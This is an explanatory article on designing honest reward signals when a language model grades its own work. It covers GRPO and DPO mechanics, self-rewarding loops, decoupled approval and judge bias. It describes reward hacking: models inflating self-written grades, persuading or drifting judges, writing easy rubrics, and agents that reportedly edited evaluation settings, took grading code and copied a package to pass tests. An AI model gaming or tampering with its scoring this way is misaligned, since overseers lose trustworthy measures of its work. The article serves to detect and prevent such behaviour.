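# Designing training signals that stay honest when the model grades itself

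## What it means for a model to grade its own work

Self-grading trains a language model on scores that come partly or entirely from its own output. For example, the model might summarize a news article and then grade the summary, and the training program might treat that grade as the measure of success. Developers use such scores because they cost little and because many tasks have no answer key. But a score that the model produces or can influence may rise for reasons unrelated to the work.

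The *policy* is the model that produces answers and that training adjusts to earn more *reward*, the number training attaches to each answer. A *judge* is a language model that scores answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a model that takes one or more samples, along with instructions and criteria, and returns a score for one sample, a comparison of two, or a ranking of several. The judge may be the policy, a copy of it or a different model. A *reference-free judge* sees the question and the answer but no correct solution. *Ground truth* is a check of quality that the policy cannot influence, such as an answer key, a hidden test or an expert's mark.

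### How a score changes the model

Reinforcement learning is a loop. The policy receives a prompt and produces an answer, the answer earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that well-rewarded answers become likelier. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces a whole family of these algorithms to one product:

change in parameters ∝ (how good the answer was) × (direction that makes the answer likelier)

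A positive score makes the model more likely to give the same answer again, and a negative score makes it less likely. The formula has no term for why the score was high.

REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, uses the reward minus a baseline as the multiplier. The baseline is often a running average of recent rewards. If recent summaries averaged 0.5, a summary with a reward of 0.8 gets a multiplier of +0.3, and one with a reward of 0.4 gets −0.1. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

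*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's multiplier is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). For example, if four summaries of one article earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the multipliers are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

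A judge that adds 0.2 to every mark doesn't change the multipliers, because the mean also rises by 0.2. But marks of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same multipliers as marks of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A trivial quirk in the judge can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference in quality, at least on prompts where nothing else separates the answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. The judge's scores only determine which answer is labelled "chosen", so scores of 9 and 3 produce the same kind of pair as scores of 7 and 6. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order from the labels. If the judge tends to score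 long summaries higher, the pairs that push the model most strongly towards length are those where it still ranks the shorter summary higher.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats REINFORCE, GRPO and related algorithms as different strategies for maximising the same expected reward. Switching algorithms changes the speed and stability of training but does not fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The traditional way to limit how far a model exploits such a reward is to penalise it for drifting too far from the starting model, but Lambert reports that many recent set-ups for training reasoning models don't use this penalty.

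### Why developers let models grade

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale example, developed at Anthropic. A model criticised and revised its own answers against a short list of written principles. AI comparisons between pairs of answers then replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Price explains much of what followed. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. For a run that needs 50,000 labels, human labels would cost at least $50,000 and model labels less than $500.

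Answer keys would be cheaper still and far harder to game, but they exist only for some tasks. Liu and colleagues note that automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code or known solutions in mathematics, need an accessible ground truth, which a summary lacks. Developers often use rubrics instead, which are lists of criteria for each prompt that a judge checks one by one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a frontier model has no stronger model to label its answers, so its developer can't always use a better judge.

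The remaining argument is that judging is sometimes easier than doing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three versions of this claim. In computational problems, checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. In aesthetics, a model may prefer better writing than it can produce. With facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it. They tested the factual version by training eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it.

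In the same experiments, the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge with this weakness would pass a summary with an outdated figure as well as one with the current figure.

We can measure whether judging helps in a given case. Song and colleagues define the *generation-verification gap* as the average quality of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the judge's scores, minus the average quality before. If 60% of a model's summaries are sound, and 75% of those its judge accepts are sound, the gap is 15 points. A judge that picks at random has a gap of zero. On mathematics problems, the smallest models in their tests had gaps of zero or below with nearly every method of judging. When larger models trained on their own filtered answers, the gap shrank to about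 zero within a handful of rounds. These were base models from 2024 and earlier, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size threshold. The shrinking gap is the more useful warning, since it means that filtering by the judge's scores can stop improving the training data.

Studies also differ somewhat on whether a model gets better at judging as it gets better at its task. Liu and colleagues find a close relationship between how well a model reasons and how well it judges reasoning, mainly in mathematics and coding. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to answer better did not make it better at checking its own answers, although training it to check did improve its answers. The two findings may be compatible, because when a model checks its own answer, the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake can also keep the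 model from noticing it. The cautious assumption for a designer is that a policy does not automatically become a better judge as it improves at its task.

### Four arrangements

Take a model that writes one-sentence summaries of news articles. Its score can come from four places.

With a *self-written grade*, the policy writes a summary and then grades it, and that grade is the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) used this setup to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with REINFORCE. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples. The ground truth for summaries was ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. For the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the ROUGE score stayed near 0.05. The same model reached a ROUGE score of about 0.20 when ROUGE itself was the reward. Each update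 reinforced the summary and the grade together, so a poor summary followed by a high grade became more likely.

With *self-judging*, the policy writes the summary, and in a separate call the same model receives the article and the summary and returns a score. If the update credits only the words of the summary, training no longer directly rewards the model for writing a high score. The policy can still learn to write summaries that suit the judge, and the judge changes with every update because it shares the policy's parameters. Self-rewarding language models work this way. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports a run in which the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B graded itself against rubrics, and describes the grader as "a moving target". Scores improved on 82.5% of samples, and the model's grading ability held up as its answers grew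 longer. The run showed nothing like the collapse that Africa and Ting saw, but the answers became less concise, clear and readable.

A *separate judge* is a different model from the policy, so updating the policy does not change the judge's parameters. The policy's summaries can still drift towards whatever the judge overrates.

Under *self-agreement*, the reward comes from comparing the policy's outputs with each other, without a model scoring them. For example, the policy writes eight summaries of the same article, and each is rewarded if it reports the same main point as most of the others. Majority-vote rewards in mathematics apply the same idea to final answers. This reward measures consistency, which tracks quality only while the model's most common answer is usually right. A policy that copies the article's opening line every time receives the maximum reward.

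### Honest signals, inflation and collusion

A training signal is *honest* when the policy's best way to raise its expected reward is to do better work or report quality accurately. Honesty here is a property of the reward rule, and one can often check it on paper before training.

The self-written grade fails the check because the top grade brings the highest reward, whatever the summary. Africa and Ting prove this for multi-step tasks, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the top grade is always available, and that honest work receives at most *r*, which is below 1. Claiming the top grade then beats any honest step by at least 1 − *r*, however heavily future rewards are discounted. For summaries worth at most 0.2, the margin is at least 0.8.

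The proof concerns the best available policy and doesn't show whether training will find it. The damage varied a good deal in the experiments. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and Mistral-7B still got 75% of its arithmetic right while overstating its grades. A model can still learn something useful for a while under a dishonest signal, which is one reason people trust such signals too long.

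*Inflation* is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality as measured by ground truth. If a judge accepts 60% of summaries at the start of a run and 90% at the end, while an expert finds 55% sound at the start and 56% at the end, nearly all of the rise is inflation. Africa and Ting use the term slightly differently, for the average grade minus average accuracy at a given point, which combines overconfidence with the effect of linking reward to the grade. In one of their conditions, the model wrote a grade but the reward depended only on ground truth. Grades on summaries were still about 0.55 too high, which was overconfidence, since nothing in training had pushed them up or given the model a reason to grade accurately. The link between grade and reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

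Random judge error slows learning without misdirecting it. If a judge reaches the right verdict and then flips it 10% of the time by chance, a good summary earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8 but still favors the good summary, and the policy can't influence the flips through its wording. If a judge instead accepts 10% of bad summaries in general but 50% of those that end with a confident flourish, adding the flourish raises a bad summary's expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5, and training will teach the policy to add it. Errors are random in the relevant sense only if they don't depend on anything the policy can vary, so a judge that makes the same mistake about the same wording every time is not making random errors, however arbitrary the mistake looks.

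Model judges tend to make systematic errors, which training can exploit. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (2026), a model and a stronger teacher model scored the same answers against the same rubrics. The model scored higher than the teacher in 56% of cases and lower in 23%, and averaged 1.23 to the teacher's 0.95. Random error would have split the disagreements about evenly, so the difference was systematic. The comparison cannot show which of the two was wrong, because the teacher is not ground truth. The model's excess over the teacher came mostly from answers that the model had scored above 1.0, and training reinforces high-scoring answers.

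*Collusion* occurs when two or more graders, or copies of one model, settle on scores that earn them high rewards but don't reflect quality. Suppose two copies of the summary writer each grade a summary, and both earn a reward when their grades match. If both give a 5 every time, they always earn the reward, but their grades carry no information about quality. A designer watching only for inflation would miss this because the scores don't rise.

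This can happen without any intent to deceive or any communication between the copies. Early in training, the policy gives most summaries a grade of 0.7 and a few a grade of 0.9. The 0.9s get more reward, so the update makes 0.9 a little likelier, and after some hundreds of rounds only high grades remain. Two copies that start with the same grading tendencies will drift to the same constant grade in the same way. Africa and Ting warn, however, that a more capable model that is aware of its situation might inflate grades even when they bring no reward, for example to influence whether its developer deploys it. Their experiments did not test for that.

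## Finding the ways a model can raise its own score

Designing a reward starts with tracing every path from the policy's output to the number the training algorithm receives. The easiest way is to work backwards from that number, identifying what computed it, what inputs that computation read, and which of those inputs the policy could have written or altered. The search can stop at inputs the policy cannot alter, such as an answer key on a machine it cannot access.

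Suppose the summary writer is now an agent that can run code. For each article, it drafts a rubric, writes a summary and grades it. A copy of the policy also grades the summary against the rubric, and a script averages the two grades and saves the resulting score to a file. This set-up gives the agent five ways to raise its score without writing better summaries. A designer can check for each one by holding the quality of the summaries fixed and seeing whether the score still changes.

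| Path | What happens | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the grade | The policy writes "10/10" and the script reads it | Swap in a different grade and keep the summary |
| Persuading the judge | The summary contains wording that the judge overrates | Add the wording to a poor summary and score it again |
| Changing the judge | The judge shares the policy's weights, so each update also alters its marks | Rescore a saved set of summaries later in the run |
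| Setting the standard | The policy drafts an easy rubric, supplies the reference answer or makes up the majority | Score the same summary against a standard that someone else wrote |
| Reaching the scoring system | The agent edits the file of marks or reads the grading code | Recompute the marks on a machine the agent cannot reach |

Persuasion is the hardest of these to prevent, because a judge has to read the answer to score it. If the judge shares weights with the policy, training the policy can also change the judge, even if the policy never writes about grading. For example, an update that makes the model more likely to write confident summaries may also make it rate them higher.

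A policy that sets its own grading standard can raise its score even when the judge is strict and accurate, which makes the problem easy to overlook. If the policy writes a rubric that asks only for one sentence, correct spelling and the name of someone in the article, a judge that applies it perfectly will give nearly every summary full marks. Under self-agreement, the policy supplies both the answer and the majority that the answer has to match.

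Africa and Ting use the word *wireheading* for manipulating how a reward is measured, as opposed to exploiting a metric that works as designed but measures the wrong thing. The two need different remedies, since a better rubric helps when a judge overrates long summaries but does nothing if the policy writes its own grade or can edit the file that stores the grades.

The last path has been reported in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation at OpenAI gained administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026. Some agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI #195*. Most designers will meet something closer to another case from the same investigation, in which an agent was asked to recreate a software package. It exploited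 a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code became more common during one training run, which then reinforced them.

### Why the top grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting's lemma covers the simplest way for a model to raise its own score, which is to write the grade itself. The lemma assumes that the model can always give itself a top grade, that a top grade always earns 1, and that honest work earns on average at most *r*, where *r* is below 1.

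The proof compares the total rewards of two policies. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay. A policy that claims the top grade at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more. A policy that does honest work for one step and then whatever earns the most reward collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the honest step lowers the total by at least 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the first policy collects 10 and the second at most 9.7. A policy that stays honest at every step collects at most 7.

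Two of these assumptions can fail. First, a designer can penalize some top grades, so that a top grade no longer always earns 1. Second, when honest work already earns full marks on a prompt, inflating the grade earns nothing extra. This is nearly true of a competent model doing single-digit arithmetic.

When the grade is the reward, a good summary and nonsense get the same reward if both are given the top grade. The reward doesn't favor either one, so the lemma doesn't predict bad work.

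### What happened in training

To separate the effect of the reward from that of being asked for a grade, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and news summaries under three conditions. In *Control*, the model only did the task, and its reward came from ground truth. In *Honest*, it also wrote a grade, but the reward still came from ground truth. In *Selfgrade*, the grade was the reward. *Honest* and *Selfgrade* used the same two-step prompt, so any difference between them came from what the reward depended on.

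In the Honest condition, which ignored the model's grades of its own work, those grades were well above its accuracy only on summaries, where the gap was about 0.55. On film reviews and arithmetic, they were about right or slightly too low.

The 0.55 probably overstates the model's overconfidence. Even Llama trained directly on ROUGE reached only about 0.20, so a grader who thought such a summary deserved 0.75 would count as inflating by 0.55. This difference in scale affects both conditions, so it doesn't explain why the figure was about 0.92 under Selfgrade. But worse summaries, along with higher grades, may have contributed to that increase.

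Africa and Ting hypothesize that summaries fared so much worse than the other tasks because honest work on an ambiguous task has a lower expected reward, which makes the certain reward of a top grade more attractive early in training. Mistral's arithmetic fits this, since it stayed fairly accurate while its grades inflated. They suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as additive sources of reward, but that is hard to reconcile with the design, in which a correct answer received no reward beyond its grade. A more likely explanation is that the model's early grades on arithmetic were roughly accurate, so correct answers received more reward and training reinforced them for a while. Once every grade is near the top, the reward barely differs from the baseline, and the model has little left to learn from.

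### Why an ignored grade can still be wrong

The Honest condition is a simple case of *decoupling*, which means making the reward independent of the policy's assessment of its own work. It removes only the incentive to inflate that assessment, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose that after a certain summary the model writes a grade of 0.9 with probability 0.8 and a grade of 0.3 with probability 0.2. REINFORCE makes whichever grade the model wrote more likely, in proportion to the reward. Before scaling by the reward, the push towards 0.9 is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when the model writes 0.9 and −0.8 when it writes 0.3, so the average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the reward depends only on the summary, it multiplies both terms by the same number, and the average stays at zero.

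If the grade is the reward, 0.9 multiplies the first term and 0.3 multiplies the second. The average push towards the higher grade is then 0.16 × 0.9 − 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.1. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this average.

If the reward ignores the model's grade, training doesn't push the grade in any direction on average, including towards accuracy, so it doesn't systematically correct a model that starts out overconfident. The grades may still shift as the model learns the task, because the same parameters produce both its answers and its grades. Making the grades accurate requires rewarding accurate grades, which makes the reward depend on the grade again, so the scoring rule must not favour high grades.

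### Decoupled approval

Ignoring the grade a model gives itself removes one way for it to raise its score, but an agent that can reach the scoring system may still alter marks it didn't write. To address this, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring an action other than the one the agent takes.

At each step the policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other. The update credits only the scored action. If the agent's behaviour corrupts the scores, the corrupted score is applied to an action that the policy chose separately.

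Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug, which deserves a mark of 1, or edit the file of marks, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next mark. In ordinary training, fixing the bug earns 1 and editing the file earns 10, so the agent learns to edit the file. In decoupled training, the supervisor scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. If the policy picks each action half the time, the recorded mark for fixing the bug is 1 or 11, depending on what the agent actually did, and averages 6. The mark for editing the file is 0 or 10 and averages 5. Fixing the bug therefore averages 1 more than editing the file, which is the true difference.

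The proof uses the same cancellation as the ignored grade. The scored action *k* receives its true approval δ(*k*) plus a corruption *c*. The expected update is the average of (δ(*k*) + *c*) times the direction that makes *k* more likely. Because the agent's actual behaviour determines *c* independently of *k*, the term with *c* equals the average corruption times the average direction. The average direction is zero, so this term vanishes and leaves the expected update that uncorrupted approval would have given.

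Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
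| Ordinary, plus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% before decoupling was added. Approval covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can optimise one step at a time and has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. The approval-trained agent still threw the blocks around when its normal route brought it close to them, and decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering. The final rate of 6% matches that of the agent whose rewards were out of reach, so it looks like accidental contact.

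The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector strongly enough to end the episode.

### What decoupling costs and what it leaves open

Decoupled approval makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge an action the agent never took, without seeing the result, and give a mark that reflects everything that would have followed. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, which is much better than most projects will have. Learning is also noisier. In the coding example, the training algorithm has to detect a difference of 1 in marks that range from 0 to 11. Uesato and colleagues ran their agents for roughly 100 million steps and describe the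 method as data-inefficient.

Implementation details also affect tampering. A second version of the method, based on Q-learning, estimates the value of each action and needs a correction for how often the policy proposes that action. Tampering was 12% with the correction and 19% without it.

The guarantee also assumes that corruption adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor is scoring. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. The exceptions are what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the mark only for themselves. Suppose editing the file adds 10 only to marks for "edit the file". If the policy chooses that action with probability *p*, its average mark is 10*p*, while fixing the bug averages 1. Editing has the higher average once *p* is above 0.1. Below that, training makes editing even less likely. Under decoupling, a policy that rarely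 tampers at the start can therefore stay safe, while one that already tampers often can get worse. Uesato and colleagues suspect a weaker guarantee of this kind holds but did not prove it.

This exception is close to the normal case for language models. A self-written grade raises the score of only the answer it comes with. A persuasive summary influences the judge through the text the judge has to score, so scoring it separately from what the agent does gives no protection. Decoupled approval suits agents that might interfere with the scoring system, but it does little about a judge that misreads answers.

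Africa and Ting caution that their results may not generalize. They tested two small models on three simple tasks, and the models could manipulate their grades only by reporting a high number. Larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly.

Decoupling also leaves in place possible indirect motives for inflating grades, such as winning people's trust, influencing deployment, or affecting which outputs go into later training. A designer can trace the last of these. Suppose a team ignores self-grades during training but then keeps only outputs the model graded 0.8 or above, along with their grades, as examples for the next round. The next model learns from the most generous grades, and the incentive to inflate them returns. The effects on trust and deployment don't pass through the reward, so changing the reward formula won't remove them.

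## Choosing between the model itself, an updated copy and a frozen copy as judge

Decoupling doesn't fix a judge that misreads answers, so developers still have to choose which model judges. The judge can be the policy with its current weights, a separate copy that the developers refresh or retrain from time to time, or a model whose weights stay frozen for the whole run. The frozen judge can start as a copy of the policy or as a different model.

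A frozen judge applies the same standard in round 100 as in round 1, but the policy may improve beyond what the judge can grade reliably. An updated judge can improve along with the policy, but its reliability then depends on its training data. If it trains on its own verdicts, its mistakes can grow along with the policy's. Training it on outside labels avoids this problem but costs money.

### The self-rewarding loop

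Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built an early version of self-judging. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the example grades, and the researchers kept those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round then had five steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
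2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5 three times, and a script averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the "chosen" and "rejected" pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

The judge's weights therefore stay fixed within a round and change between rounds. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds. They measured the quality of the model's answers by having GPT-4 compare them with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts, and the quality of its judging by how often it ranked a pair of answers in the same order as people had.

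| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer length, relative to the start | Agreement with human rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first round | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

Most of the judging skill came from human data. A model trained without the grading examples agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training raised it by only 3.0 more.

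The win rate is harder to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long answers. When the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, they also saw improvement. But accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

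### Why training on its own verdicts can make a judge drift

The loop above trains on answers, so the model's judging changes only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained judging directly by having the model also compare its own judgments, then using the better and worse ones as training pairs. This brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct's judgments closer to those of people and GPT-4. The method needed a control on length to counter what the paper calls a "length explosion".

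A judge can improve on average while one of its biases gets worse. Suppose that on some pairs the judge picks the longer, worse answer 60% of the time. It votes three times on each pair and is then trained to reproduce the majority vote. The majority picks the longer answer with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If the updated judge picks it 65% of the time, the rate rises to about 72%, 80% and 90% over the next three rounds.

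On pairs where the judge starts out right 60% of the time, the same process raises that to 90%. Real training is messier, but the process strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has, and nothing in the loop shows whether that tendency is correct.

### How a self-judge compares with a stronger judge

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a policy's verdicts differ from a stronger model's. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing code. A frozen GPT-5.4 judged each attempt against a list of criteria. The researchers then sent the same scoring requests to the policy as it was one training step earlier.

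The policy and GPT-5.4 agreed on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts, although a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%. The policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. When the two disagreed, the policy was usually more lenient, as in the earlier comparison of a model with its teacher, but GPT-5.4's verdicts can be wrong too, even though it is the stronger judge.

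The policy also became more lenient, passing 22.1% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed in the first quarter of training and 34.9% in the last. This run used GPT-5.4's scores as the reward, so the policy gained nothing from leniency. Training on the task may have changed its judging as a side effect. But the criteria also changed, and GPT-5.4 marked fewer of them as failed later on, so the remaining failures may have been harder to spot. Having the late checkpoints rescore early attempts would help separate the two explanations.

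If a judge is equally lenient with every attempt, its leniency narrows the differences between attempts without reordering them, which is why Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency the safer kind of error. Uneven leniency can change the order. In their scheme, the reward is passes minus fails, divided by the number of applicable criteria. With six criteria, an attempt that passes four earns 0.33, and one that passes three earns 0. If the judge misses two of the second attempt's failures, that attempt earns 0.67 and overtakes the first.

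The researchers also trained the policy on its own verdicts. When judging, the policy reasoned before scoring, and a criterion counted as passed only if it passed in all three separate scorings.

| Source of reward | Standard tasks solved | Harder tasks solved | Harder tasks solved in all three tries | Judge cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 31.7% | none |
| Ground truth (unit tests) | 80.0% | 59.9% | 40.4% | none |
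| Frozen GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 61.5% | 43.9% | $1,607 |
| Self-judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 36.9% | $316 |

The self-judge did well for a fifth of the price, but the policy it trained was less consistent on the harder tasks. Random rewards also raised the score on standard tasks to 74.0%, so some of the improvement over no training doesn't depend on good judging. The study didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

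The stricter scoring seems to have helped. The self-judge's policy solved 61.0% of the harder tasks with the reasoning and repeated scoring, and 54.3% without them. Requiring a criterion to pass three times works best when the judge's errors are independent. In that case, a judge that wrongly passes a criterion 30% of the time would do so three times in a row 2.7% of the time. If it makes the same mistake on every reading, the rate stays at 30%.

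### How a frozen judge falls behind

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen judge with an updated one. One copy of a small model writes difficult tasks, another copy answers them, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model scores the answers. With the frozen judge, the policy kept pace with the updated-judge version for three iterations, then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues think it levelled off because its answers had reached the limit of what the judge could tell apart.

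J-Zero updates the judge without using the judge's own verdicts. It builds pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, an answer from the model trained to answer should beat one from the model trained only to write tasks. In others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first iteration, the expected winner won 87.9% of the first type of pair but only 21.1% of the second type, the subtask pairs. With equal numbers of each, only about 55% of the judge's labels would have been right, barely better than chance. From the fourth iteration, the expected winner won more than 50% of the subtask pairs, and later 70–80%, while its win rate on the first type fell to about 66%.

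The policy still improved through all ten iterations, so the method tolerated the early errors. A designer who uses this method could leave out the subtask pairs until an outside check shows that most of them are correct. Chu and colleagues tested only small models, and their judge started as a ready-made reward model, so the results may not carry over to a judge copied from the policy.

### Anchoring the judge to checked answers

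Another way to limit drift is to combine the judge's score with ground truth. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about audio, uses a copy of the policy as the judge and refreshes it only periodically. The judge compares each answer with the others in its group. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the average is the answer's win rate. The reward is then

reward = outcome score + α × win rate

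where the outcome score comes from checking the answer and α sets the judge's weight.

Each comparison gives out one point in total, so the average win rate is always 0.5 and the judge can't inflate every score at once. But a small α doesn't always limit the judge's influence. Suppose four answers are all correct and have win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO's rescaling gives them multipliers of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether α is 0.1 or 1. The same happens when all four are wrong, so on these prompts the judge alone determines what the policy learns.

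Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also judged its own answers. Moonshot kept the judge up to date using tasks with checkable answers, which gave it outside information without new human labels. This approach assumes that a judge that improves on tasks like maths will also improve on tasks like summaries, which have no answer key.

### When a model prefers its own answers

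A self-judge might also favour answers simply because it wrote them. The usual test shows the judge its own answer and another model's, without saying which is which, and counts how often the judge picks its own. But a model that writes better answers should pick its own more often even if it has no such bias.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated deserved from harmful preference using maths, factual and coding questions with known answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then took the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two figures:

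- The deserved share is the percentage of the judge's picks of its own answer that were correct.
- The harmful rate is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong.

A judge can have a high deserved share and a high harmful rate at once. Suppose its own answer is right in 80 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in 78 of those 80 and in 15 of the other 20. Its deserved share is 78 out of 93, or 84%, and its harmful rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The largest Qwen model in the study had a deserved share of about 97% on maths and a harmful rate of 86%. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong. Reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate.

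Part of that rate may reflect hard questions, since a judge that gets a question wrong may also favour another model's wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate at which the judge favours wrong answers written by a similarly capable model. If a judge favours its own wrong answers 75% of the time and the other model's 70% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference. Switching to an equally capable judge could remove those 5 points, but most of the errors would probably remain.

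Newer models don't all score their own answers higher than others'. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher on average and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Labels identifying who wrote an answer did bias the scores, in both directions, so a judge shouldn't see them. Using a sibling model may not avoid bias either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family.

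If a judge gives all of its own answers the same bonus, the bonus has no effect on GRPO training when the policy wrote every answer in the group, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. But a judge that misses particular mistakes gives extra reward only to the answers that contain them, and subtracting the average doesn't remove that advantage.

### Changing the rubric while the judge stays frozen

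A judge's standard also depends on its rubric, which can change while its weights stay fixed. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on writing and roleplay with a frozen 27-billion-parameter judge. Every five steps, an AI agent looked for problems in recent answers and scores, then proposed changes to the criteria and to how the scores were combined. The system tested each proposal on the same set of answers and kept the old version if none was better.

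On writing tasks, 7.7% of answers showed known signs of reward hacking before training. The rate rose to 13.8% under a fixed rubric but fell to 6.5% under EvoRS. Using the final EvoRS reward system unchanged from the start of training gave a roleplay score of 60.6, compared with 65.7 for the full method. This may be because a fixed standard, even a well-designed one, gives the policy more time to learn its weaknesses.

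In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes the rubrics and a frozen smaller model applies them. The method, RACE, switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer when scores bunch near the top. With a fixed schedule, 44% of groups had identical scores by step 1,000. The overall rate with RACE was 24.5%, but the two figures come from separate analyses.

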